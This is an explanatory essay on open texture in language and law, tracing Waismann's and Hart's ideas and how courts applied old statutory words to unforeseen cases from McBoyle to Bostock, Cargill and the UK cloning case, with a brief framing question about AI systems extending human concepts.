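# Open texture and hard cases: how courts extend words to situations nobody foresaw, and whether AI systems could extend human concepts the same way

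## Why no definition covers every case

Most everyday concepts have open texture, which means that however carefully people define a word, a situation may arise in which neither the definition nor past use settles whether the word applies. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in 1945 as a point about language in general, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied it to law about fifteen years later. Lawyers have argued about it ever since, because judges must regularly apply general words to events that the people who wrote those words did not have in mind.

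The United States Supreme Court faced such an event in 1931, in *McBoyle v. United States*. William McBoyle was accused of having a stolen airplane taken from Illinois to Oklahoma. A 1919 federal law made it a crime to move a stolen motor vehicle across state lines. Its definition of "motor vehicle" began with automobiles and ended with "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An airplane propels itself and does not run on rails, but nobody in Congress had mentioned airplanes in the debates. The trial court convicted McBoyle, and an appeals panel upheld the verdict over one dissent. The Supreme Court then overturned the conviction. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that in everyday speech "vehicle" calls up the picture of a thing that moves on land.

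Lawyers call a dispute like this a hard case, meaning that existing legal materials do not plainly dictate the result and competent judges read them differently. The Supreme Court's decision became a precedent, which later courts must follow or explain why they need not. Congress eventually added aircraft to the statute, and federal law now defines an aircraft as "any contrivance now known or hereafter invented" for flight in the air. It is still unclear whether that definition covers a hovercraft, which rides just above the ground on a cushion of air.

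An AI system that models the world using concepts humans don't have raises the same question. Its makers would want words such as "harm" or "consent" to keep guiding it in situations that people have never had to describe.

### Waismann's argument

Waismann had belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists led by Moritz Schlick, who held that the meaning of a proposition is the method of its verification. According to Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, Waismann set out to refute this doctrine. If Schlick was right, anyone who understands the sentence "There is a cat next door" should know what would conclusively establish it, but Waismann argued in *Verifiability* (1945, reprinted 1968) that nothing would.

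Suppose someone sees the cat next door, pats it and gets it to purr. Later the creature grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The observer may know everything about the animal and still be unable to say whether it is a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties, because there is no established practice of applying the word "cat" to such a thing or of withholding it. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, turn the example into a definition. A predicate *P* has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that nothing in the established use of *P* or in the non-linguistic facts determines whether *P* holds of *a*.

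Waismann argues that the problem affects scientific terms as well as everyday words. His next example is gold, which a chemist can define by the lines in its spectrum. He imagines a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold, yet emits a new sort of radiation. Waismann grants that such things do not happen, but his argument requires only that they could.

Adding a clause to a definition settles only the cases somebody has thought of. Suppose gold is defined by its spectrum and a set of other tests, and a sample that meets the definition emits a new kind of radiation. A clause saying that gold emits no such radiation would exclude this sample, but it would not settle whether a sample is gold if it passes every test, including the new one, and then turns to lead whenever it is left in the dark overnight. On Waismann's account, people limit a concept only in some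 directions, by contrasting it with the alternatives they have met. They distinguish gold from other metals and from alloys, which is enough for their needs, and draw no boundary in other directions. Each new clause adds a boundary in one more direction, but nobody has a list of all the directions, so nobody can know that the definition is complete.

New clauses also bring in new words. "Radiation" and "emits" are empirical terms like "gold", and they have open texture too. Shapiro and Roberts, discussing a different definition, make the general point that a definition can be no more precise than its least precise term.

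Waismann held that mathematical concepts do not have open texture. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2022) explains why with the natural numbers, which an inductive definition constructs one after another, so that no doubtful case can turn up. Nobody could test Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, by checking every even number, because there are infinitely many. But each of them is clearly an even number, whereas we may come across something that is neither clearly a cat nor clearly not one.

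Waismann also argued that nobody can describe a real object completely, as a geometer can describe a triangle. However many of a chair's features, relations and past events a person lists, there is always another to add. "Any real thing is inexhaustible", as he put it in a later paper. This would be true even if every word had sharp limits, but Ogleznev explains how the incompleteness of descriptions also affects definitions. People cannot verify an empirical statement conclusively because they cannot define its terms exhaustively, and they cannot define the terms exhaustively because they cannot give a complete empirical description. A feature that nobody has yet described may turn out to matter to whether the word applies.

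### Vagueness and ambiguity

Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose before he is bald. The word "bald" is vague because its present use leaves actual borderline cases unclear. People who use the word already know roughly where those cases lie, and if they cause trouble, people can agree on a line. Shapiro and Roberts, for example, suggest calling a man tall if and only if his height is at least 1.835 metres.

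Ambiguity is a separate problem. "Bank" can mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money, and each meaning may be perfectly clear. The hearer only needs to know which one the speaker meant, and can usually tell from the surrounding words.

The best example of open texture is the word "mother", which Shapiro and Roberts take from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. Until the late twentieth century, the woman who produced the egg was also the woman who carried the child, and speakers took this for granted. The word is not vague, since every known case was clear and even a careful speaker had no borderline to settle in advance. Then doctors learned to move an embryo from one woman to another. Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture often comes to light this way, when a presupposition of a word's normal use fails. Speakers can then decide the new case by common consent,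 let the word split into two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Any of these will settle the case at hand, but some open texture can remain.

Waismann called open texture "something like possibility of vagueness", and held that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but never open texture. The height rule is a small example of this. It sets an exact cutoff on the assumption that a man has one height, though most people are a centimetre or so taller in the morning than at night.

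### Hart's park

Waismann saw the parallel with law himself. *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (Bix, 1991) quotes a posthumous book in which Waismann calls a closed system of laws, able to solve any imaginable conflict for all time, a "Utopian fantasy". He wrote that every legal system has gaps, which people usually notice and fill only when particular events reveal them.

*Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) gives the example that most later writers have used, a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart reasons that people can guide one another by rules only if the general words in those rules have some standard instances that nobody doubts. These instances make up the core of the rule. Around the core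 is a penumbra of debatable cases, each of which has some features of the standard instance and lacks others. Roller skates, for example, make noise and may knock someone over, but on a far smaller scale than a car, and they give off no fumes.

In borderline cases, which Hart calls the penumbra, somebody has to decide whether a rule applies, because facts do not come already classified. In his example of a rule banning vehicles from a park, a judge cannot deduce whether the rule covers a toy car until someone has settled whether a toy car counts as a vehicle. Hart concluded that judges exercise discretion in such cases.

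Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart almost certainly took the airplane on his list from *McBoyle*, and suspects he heard of the case while visiting Harvard in 1956–57. According to Schauer, Hart used the park example to answer the American legal realists, a loose school of the 1930s that had stressed how little legal rules determine what judges do. Hart thought they had spent too long on difficult appeals. Few people go to court over whether a family car may drive across the lawn, so the disputes that reach the higher courts come disproportionately from the penumbra and are a poor guide to how rules work in ordinary cases. At least one realist, Karl Llewellyn, had already conceded this. Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the debate, denied that words alone could fix even the core, and offered as a counterexample a working army truck mounted on a pedestal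 as a war memorial.

Hart adopted the phrase "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961), crediting Waismann in an endnote. Bix argues that Hart changed the idea considerably. Waismann was concerned with experiences that nobody can yet imagine, whereas the legislators in Hart's example were thinking about cars and overlooked roller skates and golf carts, which they could easily have imagined.

Hart also considered the aim of the person who makes the rule. Waismann had no use for this, since no such aim is involved in asking whether a gigantic cat is still a cat. The legislators who banned vehicles from the park definitely meant to keep out cars, buses and motorcycles. They had no definite aim about toy cars, because they had never asked themselves whether peace in the park matters more than the pleasure of the children who would drive them. When the case arises, someone must choose between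 those interests, and that choice settles what "vehicle" means in that rule.

Bix identifies another difference between rules and descriptions. If a friend points at a skateboard in the park and calls it "that vehicle", the word is odd but the listener understands. Such loose usage is often harmless in conversation. It matters much more in a rule that guides conduct on an indefinite number of occasions, because the rule's exact scope determines who has broken it. A small departure from the standard car is therefore enough to raise a legal question, whereas Waismann needed a case as extreme as a resurrection to raise doubt about a description.

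Bix argues that Hart never proved from the nature of words that judges must have discretion. At times Hart seems to concede that a legal system could avoid discretion by attaching a fixed list of conditions to each term and applying the list whatever happened. He objected that such a system would be too inflexible to meet changing circumstances, which is an argument about good government rather than about the nature of words. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, separates language from law more sharply. He argues that legal rules share whatever open texture their language has, and that any extra openness is a contingent feature of certain rules in certain systems, not part of the nature of law.

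### Old vagueness, or remote fantasy

Some critics hold that Hart's open texture is only vagueness under another name. Thornton argues that it has more in common with what legal scholars write about vagueness generally than with anything in Waismann, and blames the translation. Waismann's German phrase was *Porosität der Begriffe*, "porosity of concepts". The English version dropped the word "concepts", which left writers free to apply "open texture" to laws, rules and much else.

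The critics are largely right about roller skates. Everyone in 1958 knew what roller skates were, and a town council that cared about them could have named them in the rule, so by Waismann's own test this is a case of vagueness. But Bix describes a draughtsman who spends many hours listing every object that might appear in a park and might pass for a vehicle, with a clause for each. The cases that remain are those the draughtsman could not think of, and they begin to resemble Waismann's. No council in 1958, however diligent, would have written a clause for delivery robots. Vagueness and open texture therefore differ in degree, and a drafter who removes the vagueness still leaves some open texture.

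The opposite complaint is that Waismann's cases are too fantastic to matter, and Thornton cites legal scholars, including Timothy Endicott, who think lawyers can ignore open texture. A related objection comes from a view in the philosophy of science that Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke made popular. On this view, words such as "gold" refer to whatever shares the underlying nature of the familiar samples, so science will in time settle the strange cases, and the concept was never open. Shapiro and Roberts take no position on the metaphysics, but they reply that people classify for many purposes besides scientific ones. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. The Supreme Court used the cook's classification in *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), when it held that tomatoes were vegetables for the purposes of a tariff. Besides, "vehicle" and "park" name things people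 make, so no future physics will reveal a hidden nature that they share.

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* traces the idea back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's work and makes a further criticism, that Waismann does not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The cat example invites this confusion because it starts with someone trying to make sure of a fact. The mother example avoids it because the doctors can know every biological fact and still be unsure how to apply the word.

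Courts have also faced this problem. A California parentage statute adopted in 1975, three years before the first birth from in vitro fertilisation, let a woman establish that she was a child's mother by proving that she had given birth or by genetic evidence. In *Johnson v. Calvert* (1993), one woman had given birth to the child and another was its genetic mother. A philosopher can leave the gigantic cat unclassified, but Schauer stresses in *Friedrich Waismann and the Distinctive Logic of Legal Language* that a court has to give a decision even when it does not know what to say. The California Supreme Court held that the child had one legal mother, the woman who had intended to bring about the birth and raise the child as her own. One justice dissented and would have asked instead what was best for the child.

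## Following the ordinary meaning of the words

Judges who face a case that nobody foresaw usually start with the words of the statute. Textualists hold that judges should rely on those words alone, applying the meaning they had for ordinary readers when the legislature adopted them, even where the result seems to miss the legislature's aim. Antonin Scalia, who sat on the United States Supreme Court from 1986 to 2016, did more than anyone to spread this view, and justices who disagree about much else now base their arguments on the ordinary meaning of the text.

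### Why stop at the words

The simplest argument for following the ordinary meaning is constitutional. A bill normally becomes federal law when both houses of Congress pass the same wording and the President signs it. Members don't vote on the reasons behind the wording, and their own reasons may differ. Representative Howard Smith proposed adding "sex" to the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. According to some accounts, which Justice Neil Gorsuch cites in the Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), Smith hoped the addition would defeat the bill. Judges can still apply the word even though they could not carry out that purpose.

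Statutes are also compromises. Frank Easterbrook, a Chicago law professor who later became a federal appeals judge, argued in the 1980s that a statute's limits are as much a part of the deal as its aims. Suppose some legislators want to ban every fast-firing gun, others want to ban none, and they settle on a ban that depends on how the trigger works. A judge who extends it to any gun that fires as fast gives the first group what it could not win in the vote. John Manning of Harvard applied similar reasoning to statutes that seem to produce absurd results. Legislators may have needed an odd provision to get a majority, and a court usually cannot tell whether the provision was a compromise or a mistake.

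Ordinary meaning also matters to the people who have to obey a statute, because they can read it but can't know what the legislators who passed it had in mind. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting in *Bostock*, adds that voters need readable laws, since they can hardly hold representatives to account for a meaning that only judges can find.

Schauer's defence is more candid, because he admits that following the words will sometimes produce a bad result. One of his examples is a federal law that required people to file certain papers "prior to December 31". Congress very probably meant to include the last day of the year, but in *United States v. Locke* (1985) the Supreme Court enforced the words against people who had filed on the 31st. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978) it enforced the Endangered Species Act to protect the habitat of the snail darter, a three-inch fish, while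 conceding that this would sacrifice millions of dollars and a great public benefit.

Schauer regards such results as the tradeoff for not letting judges, bureaucrats and police officers rewrite a rule whenever they think another outcome would be better, since they will sometimes be mistaken. A legal system may do better if its judges do not always aim at the best result, just as some people think trials are more just when each lawyer fights for a client and not for justice. This argument is about institutions, not language, and it depends on how often judges would go wrong if they had the power. Schauer does not think every legal system must make the same choice, and he points out that American courts have also set clear words aside many times.

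### Finding the ordinary meaning

"The good textualist is not a literalist", Scalia wrote, and Kavanaugh illustrates the difference in *Bostock* with a park's ban on vehicles. Read literally, the ban covers baby strollers, but no good judge would apply it to them, because people do not ordinarily call a stroller a vehicle.

The date of a law matters as well, because the meaning of words can change. In *New Prime v. Oliveira* (2019), the Supreme Court held that readers in 1925 applied the phrase "contracts of employment", in an arbitration law of that year, to independent contractors as well as employees. To a modern reader the phrase seems to cover only employees. Judges look for such changes in dictionaries of the period and in other statutes. Some also read what legislators said in debate, though a strict textualist treats this as evidence of how people used a word, not of what Congress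 hoped to achieve.

Dictionaries mostly define single words, and a phrase can cover less than its parts suggest. A washing machine is not just any machine that washes something. The telephone company AT&T claimed that a law protecting "personal privacy" covered the company, because the law counted corporations as persons. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2011, observing that "personal privacy" suggests human concerns that a company does not have.

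Judges also use canons of construction, which are rules of thumb about how people write and read laws. According to the canon *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things like those on the list. In *McBoyle v. United States*, Holmes (1931) reasoned this way about the stolen airplane, though he did not name the canon. The definition listed automobiles, trucks, wagons and motorcycles before the general phrase, and Holmes inferred that all of it referred to things that run on land. He conceded that "vehicle" could include aircraft, and that Congress had used it that way in a tariff law of 1922. But a tariff law of 1930 expressly excluded aircraft, and the wording of the theft law followed that of older state laws on motor vehicles. Airplanes were also well known by 1919, so their absence from such a careful list was stronger evidence that Congress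 had not meant to include them.

Holmes went no further for two reasons. First, a criminal law should give fair warning in language that ordinary people understand, even if thieves rarely read it. Second, a court should not extend a statute because it guesses that the legislature would have chosen broader words if it had thought of the case. No justice dissented, and McBoyle avoided three years in prison and a $2,000 fine.

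Textualists' refusal to guess gives them a default for unforeseen cases. If the ordinary meaning does not reach the new thing, the statute does not apply, and the legislature can extend it. This default is easy to follow in a criminal case, where the court can acquit. It would not have helped the judges in *Johnson v. Calvert*, who had to name somebody as the child's mother.

The default also assumes that judges can tell where the ordinary meaning stops. That holds in the December deadline case, where the words are clear and only the result is troubling, but judges could not tell from the ordinary meaning of "cat" whether a statute protecting cats covered Waismann's gigantic animal.

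### What words mean and what people expect of them

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to fire anyone because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Clayton County, Georgia, fired Gerald Bostock, a child welfare advocate, shortly after he joined a gay softball league. A skydiving company fired Donald Zarda days after he mentioned that he was gay. A funeral home fired Aimee Stephens, who had presented as a man when it hired her, after she wrote that she would be living and working as a woman. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that firing someone for being gay or transgender is firing them because of sex.

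Gorsuch, writing for the majority, accepted for the sake of argument that "sex" in 1964 meant only the biological distinction between male and female. His argument rested on the words "because of", which earlier decisions had read as a but-for test, in which a court changes one fact and sees whether the outcome changes. An employer might have two employees, a man and a woman, who are both attracted to men and whom it regards as otherwise identical. If it fires the man for this attraction and keeps the woman, the man's sex made the difference. Sex does not have to be the only cause or the main one.

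The employers objected that the comparison changes two things at once, because a woman attracted to men differs from Bostock in both sex and sexual orientation. To isolate sex, they argued, one should compare him with a woman attracted to women, whom the county would also have fired. Gorsuch answered with the example of an employer who hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries. When a woman applies to be a mechanic, this employer could likewise insist on comparing her with a man who applies to be a secretary. Both applicants defy the same ideas about men's and women's work, and the employer would reject both, but everyone agrees that this is sex discrimination.

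Kavanaugh's dissent disputed little of this logic. He assumed that firing a man for being gay might literally involve a distinction based on sex, but argued that the whole phrase means something narrower to ordinary speakers. Suppose an employer has a staff of a straight man, a straight woman, a gay man and a lesbian, and must dismiss two of them. An employer hostile to women will dismiss the two women, while one hostile to gay people will dismiss the gay man and the lesbian. People think of these as different prejudices, and Congress had long legislated about them separately. The first ten federal appeals courts to consider the question, with some thirty judges among them, had all ruled against the employees.

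Gorsuch granted that the employees would probably have told a friend they lost their jobs for being gay or transgender, not because of their sex. But he said that people in conversation mention the most informative cause, whereas Title VII covers every but-for cause. The Court had ruled in 1971 against a company that refused to hire mothers of young children, although a woman it rejected would probably have said the reason was motherhood, not sex. The two sides therefore also disagreed about whether to read "because of" in its conversational or its legal sense. Schauer observes that words such as "trespass" and "contract" have legal meanings that differ from their everyday ones and can be just as plain. A judge told to follow the plain meaning still has to choose between the two.

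Both opinions rely on *McBoyle*. Kavanaugh cites it as a case in which ordinary meaning prevailed over literal meaning. Gorsuch reads it as a decision about what "vehicle" meant in 1919, and says that the employers offered no comparable evidence about any of the words in Title VII.

Justice Samuel Alito, in a separate dissent, compared the majority opinion to a pirate ship sailing under a textualist flag. He argued that a survey of every American in 1964 would have found hardly anyone who thought sex discrimination included discrimination based on sexual orientation. The majority's reply depends on separating what a word means from what its users expect it to cover. Suppose a law of 1900 bans poisonous colouring in sweets, and chemists discover in 1950 that a popular dye is poisonous. Nobody in 1900 expected the ban to cover that dye, but the meaning of "poisonous" has not changed, and few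 people would say the dye is exempt.

Title VII has often surprised people in this way. In 1965 the agency that enforces it thought that listing men's and women's jobs separately was merely helpful to applicants. Some courts of the 1970s held that an employer could fire a woman for refusing his sexual advances. In 1998 the Supreme Court unanimously applied the law to a man who complained of sexual harassment by other men. Gorsuch also doubted that anyone could administer a test of expectations, which would have to specify how many people must have foreseen an application and how soon after the law passed. One of the claims he cited from gay and transgender employees dates from 1969, five years after the law passed.

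The dye is an easier case than *Bostock*. Chemists had learned something new about the dye, but people in 1964 already knew that employers fired gay people. The new element in *Bostock* was mainly an argument about the words. Alito can say that if almost nobody noticed an implication for decades, the phrase probably never carried it. This is a serious objection to a theory that ties meaning to how ordinary readers understand words. Gorsuch's best answer is that many judges also failed to see anything wrong with refusing to hire mothers.

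The employers also relied on the canon that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", meaning that it does not make fundamental changes through vague or minor provisions. Gorsuch agreed that the ruling was a fundamental change, but he found that the canon did not apply because the ban on sex discrimination is a broadly worded part of a major law.

### Triggers and gun kits

A 1934 federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "automatically" and "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock replaces the part of a semiautomatic rifle that rests against the shoulder, and lets the rest of the rifle slide back and forth. The shooter keeps the trigger finger still on a ledge and pushes the rifle forward with the other hand. The recoil from each shot drives the rifle back, which releases the trigger, and the forward push then bumps the trigger against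 the finger again. A rifle with a bump stock can fire 400 to 800 rounds a minute, while a professional sport shooter without the device manages about 180.

The ATF, the federal agency that regulates firearms, had concluded more than ten times that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. In October 2017, a gunman using such rifles killed 58 people at a concert in Las Vegas and wounded over 500. The agency reversed its position the next year and ordered owners to destroy the devices or hand them in. Michael Cargill handed in two under protest and sued. The Supreme Court ruled for him, six to three, in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024).

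Both sides used the same 1933 dictionary, which defines a thing's function as the mode of action by which it fulfils its purpose. Justice Clarence Thomas, for the majority, took this to mean the physical movement of the trigger. The trigger has to reset before every shot, he reasoned, so each shot requires a separate function. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, took it to mean the act by which the shooter starts the firing. On her reading, one pull is enough, because the gun goes on firing while the shooter pushes forward. Evidence from 1934 supported her, since the president of the National Rifle Association, who suggested the phrase to Congress, had treated it as equivalent to "a single pull of the trigger".

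They also disagreed about the word "automatically". Thomas reasoned that the shooter must not only work the trigger but also keep just the right pressure on the front grip. Sotomayor answered that a soldier firing an M16, a standard military machine gun, has to keep up pressure too. Thomas replied that the soldier presses on the trigger itself, so that pressure is part of the trigger's function.

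Sotomayor also invoked the presumption against ineffectiveness, a canon Scalia had endorsed, under which courts avoid readings that make a law easy to evade. She argued that a ban on M16s achieves much less if people can buy a device that makes a legal rifle fire at a similar rate. One company advertised its bump stocks as the closest thing to fully automatic fire that was still legal. Thomas read the canon more narrowly, writing that it excludes only readings that make a law useless, and that the majority's reading still covered all traditional machine guns. The canon could not decide the case because the justices disagreed about how much evasion a reading may allow.

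Alito joined the majority in *Cargill*, but added that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock. He wrote that the text was clear, so the Court had to follow it. In *Bostock* he had relied heavily on what people would have thought when that statute was passed. His defenders can say that he was using their views as evidence of meaning, and that in *Cargill* he found the meaning clear without such evidence.

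A year later the Court read another gun law more broadly. The Gun Control Act of 1968 regulates any "weapon" that fires a projectile by means of an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. Companies had begun to sell kits of parts from which buyers could assemble guns without serial numbers. In 2022 the ATF issued a rule covering such kits. Challengers sued, arguing that the kits fell outside the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

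In *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, Gorsuch (2025) held for seven justices that the Gun Control Act covers at least some gun parts kits. He noted that "weapon" is what linguists call an artifact noun, a word for something people make, and that speakers often use such nouns for unfinished things. A writer may ask for opinions on her new novel when she has only an incomplete manuscript. Someone who comes home from IKEA with flat boxes says he has bought a table. The New Republic's *The Supreme Court's Illusory Consensus on Ghost Guns* reports another example from the opinion, an ATF test in which a person who had never seen the kit built a gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and YouTube videos. Thomas and Alito dissented. Thomas argued that Congress could have regulated gun parts in general, or any object that people can easily turn into a gun, but had not.

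The argument from artifact nouns helps explain how an old word can cover a new product without being stretched. People classify guns and tables partly by what their makers intend them to do, and Gorsuch, as quoted by the Constitutional Accountability Center, described some kits as instruments of combat with an obvious intended function. Ordinary meaning therefore includes purpose, though the purpose is the manufacturer's and not the legislature's. The argument does not show how unfinished a thing can be and still count as a gun or a table. People call a boxed table a table, but not a plank, and ordinary usage has no cutoff between the two. The Court did not need one because, as the Independent Institute explains, it treated the case as a challenge to the whole rule, which failed once the Court found that the rule validly covered some products.

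### How much choice remains

Critics say that textualism leaves judges free to choose the result they want, and these decisions give that criticism some support. In *Bostock* Gorsuch found no ambiguity in the statute, while Kavanaugh thought the opposite answer was plain. In *Cargill* Alito wrote that there was no other way to read the law, and Sotomayor, who dissented, wrote, "This is not a hard case." If both sides find the text clear and reach opposite results, its clarity cannot explain the decision. Fidelity to the text does not determine whether judges should read words singly or as a phrase, or whether they should consider the action of a mechanism or that of the person using it, so the justices had to choose.

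One reply is that people can misapply a sound method, which is roughly what the dissenters said of the majority in *Bostock*. That may be true, but it does not help a judge tell which side is wrong. A better reply compares textualism with the alternatives. Textualists disagree largely about how people used certain words at a certain date, and evidence such as surveys and, more recently, the output of language models can bear on that. Their method also excludes some arguments. Kavanaugh called the policy case for protecting gay employees "very weighty" but still voted against them because he thought only Congress could amend the Act.

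The justices have not always divided by the party of the president who appointed them. The majorities in *Bostock* and *VanDerStok* included appointees of both parties. Boden (2025) notes in *Ghost guns case shows justices seriously engaging with statutory text* that both sides in *VanDerStok* examined the statute closely without deferring to the agency. In *Cargill*, however, Republican presidents had appointed all six justices in the majority, and Democratic presidents had appointed the three dissenters.

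Textualists also rely on Congress to correct results it dislikes. Congress amended the Endangered Species Act in the same year as the snail darter decision. Members introduced bills to ban bump stocks within days of the Las Vegas shooting, but none had become law when the Court decided *Cargill* more than six years later.

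## Following the purpose of the law

Purposivists hold that judges should read a statute to carry out the legislature's purpose in enacting it. Faced with something new, a purposivist judge asks whether it raises the problem the legislature was trying to solve, even if people would not ordinarily call it by the statute's words. Lon Fuller gave this view its best-known defence in his reply to Hart, where he argued that nobody can apply even an easy rule without some idea of what it is for.

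### The truck and the sleeping passenger

Hart thought that the words of a rule settle its core cases, and that judges need to consider its aim only in the penumbra. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, argued that core cases seem clear because the answer is the same under any purpose the rule might plausibly have. A ban on vehicles in a park might serve to keep the park quiet or to protect people strolling there, and a noisy car has to stay out either way. Nobody asks whether the car is a Ford or a Cadillac, because the difference could not matter to any plausible purpose. People reach the answer so quickly that they do not notice they have thought about purpose.

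In Fuller's example, some local patriots want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park, while other citizens think it would be an eyesore and cite the rule against vehicles. Fuller asked whether the truck belongs to the core or the penumbra, and thought Hart's theory had no good answer.

His other example is a statute that fines anyone five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. The police bring two men before a judge. One was waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, and an officer heard him snoring gently as he sat upright. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the officer arrested him before he fell asleep. Fuller suggests that a judge could fine only the second man and still be faithful to the law, by reading "sleep" to mean something like stretching out on a bench or floor to spend the night.

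Freeing the passenger is easier to defend than fining the other man. The statute's words cover the passenger but not the other man, who could have read them and thought himself safe as long as he stayed awake. Holmes's point in *McBoyle* about fair warning therefore counts against the fine but not the acquittal.

### What the examples prove

Schauer considers the station a better example than the truck. Someone might argue that a truck fixed to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle because it cannot go anywhere, in which case the rule's wording gives a sensible result after all. Schauer finds this argument weak, since people speak of "disabled vehicles", but no one could make a similar argument about the passenger, who was plainly asleep.

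According to Schauer, Fuller does show that clear words can lead to a foolish result, and American judges have sometimes refused to accept such results. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), the Supreme Court held that a law against obstructing the mail did not apply to an officer who had arrested a mail carrier. In *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892), it held that a church could bring in a pastor from abroad despite a law against paying for the passage of foreign workers. Scholars still dispute whether the Court understood that law's history correctly.

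Schauer argues that Fuller's truck example depends on words having meaning before anyone supplies a purpose, so it does not show that they have none until then. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies as their memorial, nobody would have thought to invoke the rule. The truck causes trouble only because everyone can see, before asking what the rule is for, that a truck is a vehicle and poppies are not.

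The judge in both examples therefore has to decide whether to apply a rule whose words clearly cover the case. Everybody knows that the passenger slept, so the difficulty isn't open texture, as it is when nobody knows whether to call Waismann's gigantic creature a cat. Hart later granted, in the preface to a 1983 collection of his essays, that a legal system could define the core of its rules by purpose instead of language. Schauer thinks the remaining disagreement is whether every legal system must do so, as Fuller believed, or only may. He thinks American law uses both purpose and language. Judges sometimes set aside clear words, but a driver who arrives with a family and a picnic, reads the sign at the park gate and turns around is also following the law.

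Fuller's account of why a car is an easy case is more useful for unforeseen cases than his counterexamples are. If a case is easy when every plausible purpose of the rule points to the same answer, then something nobody had imagined can also be an easy case. The judge only has to know those purposes.

### Reasonable legislators

Henry Hart (no relation to H. L. A. Hart) and Albert Sacks, who taught at Harvard with Fuller, set out a method for finding a law's purpose in *The Legal Process*, course materials that circulated among American law schools from 1958 and appeared as a book only in 1994. A judge should compare the new law with the old and ask why reasonable people would have made the change. The judge should assume that the legislature consisted of reasonable people pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably, unless the contrary is unmistakable. The judge then reads the words to carry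 out the purpose as well as possible, but must not give them a meaning they cannot have.

Hart and Sacks knew that legislators sometimes vote for selfish and short-term reasons, and they told judges to disregard those reasons. As Schauer reads him, Fuller also cared about the purpose a reasonable person would see in a law, not what its drafters had in mind. This approach partly answers the textualists' complaint that the members of a legislature have no single intention. It also lets a judge ask what a law is for when no legislator ever thought about the case, though the judge then decides what counts as reasonable.

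### Embryos without fertilisation

In 1990 the British Parliament passed an Act to regulate the creation and use of human embryos outside the body. The Act makes it a crime to do this work without a licence from a public authority. It defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Six years later, scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep by cell nuclear replacement, replacing the nucleus of an unfertilised egg with one from an adult sheep's cell. *Quintavalle, cloning and the Purposive Approach* (Howells, 2010) explains that this process involves no fertilisation. On a literal reading, a human embryo made in the same way would not be an embryo under the Act.

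The government had assumed that the Act covered such embryos. Its lawyers had advised that anyone who created an embryo, by fertilisation or in any other way, needed a licence, according to Hansard (2001), the official record of parliamentary debates. The Pro-Life Alliance, a campaign group, asked the courts to rule that the authority had no power to license cloning research. *Cell phoney*, a journal article on the case, points out that if the Alliance was right about the definition, cloned human embryos would be unregulated.

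The first judge agreed with the Alliance in November 2001. Within three weeks Parliament made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman, but the new law did not regulate laboratory research. The Court of Appeal reversed the judge's ruling in January 2002. In March 2003 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, unanimously held that the 1990 Act covered cloned embryos.

According to e-lawresources' *R v S of S for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, Lord Bingham, who gave the leading judgment, described the court's task as giving effect to Parliament's purpose "within the permissible bounds of interpretation". He took the purpose from the whole Act and the events that led to it, and concluded that Parliament wanted to protect live human embryos created outside the body. Parliament had taken for granted how people would create them.

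He then explained how an Act could apply to something new without its meaning changing. He wrote that an Act about dogs can never apply to cats, but it can apply to animals that people regard as dogs now, even if they did not when Parliament passed it. Lawyers describe such a statute as "always speaking". According to the summary of his opinion in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, Lord Steyn treated this as the general rule, with an exception for Acts that deal only with a particular problem.

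Lord Bingham limited such extensions by adopting a test that Lord Wilberforce had proposed in 1981. A court may apply a statute to a new state of affairs if the new facts belong to the same genus as those for which Parliament framed its policy, or if the statute has a clear purpose that only the extension can fulfil. It should be less willing if Parliament designed the Act to be restrictive, and much less willing if the new subject differs in kind or dimension from the old one. It must never fill a gap by asking what Parliament would have done if it had thought of the case. Holmes had refused to make the same guess in *McBoyle*.

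Applying the test, Lord Bingham found that a cloned embryo and a fertilised one are very similar organisms. The cloned one would grow into a copy of the person who supplied the nucleus, but he thought this was a reason to regulate it. He found it harder to say whether the Act was restrictive, since it permitted some research and limited the rest. He concluded that loyalty to the Act's purpose required regulating activities that did not differ significantly from those it already covered.

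Lord Bingham read the remaining words, "where fertilisation is complete", as setting when an embryo begins to count as one, not which kinds of embryo count. He noted that the next line of the definition included eggs still in the process of fertilisation, which seemed to contradict those words.

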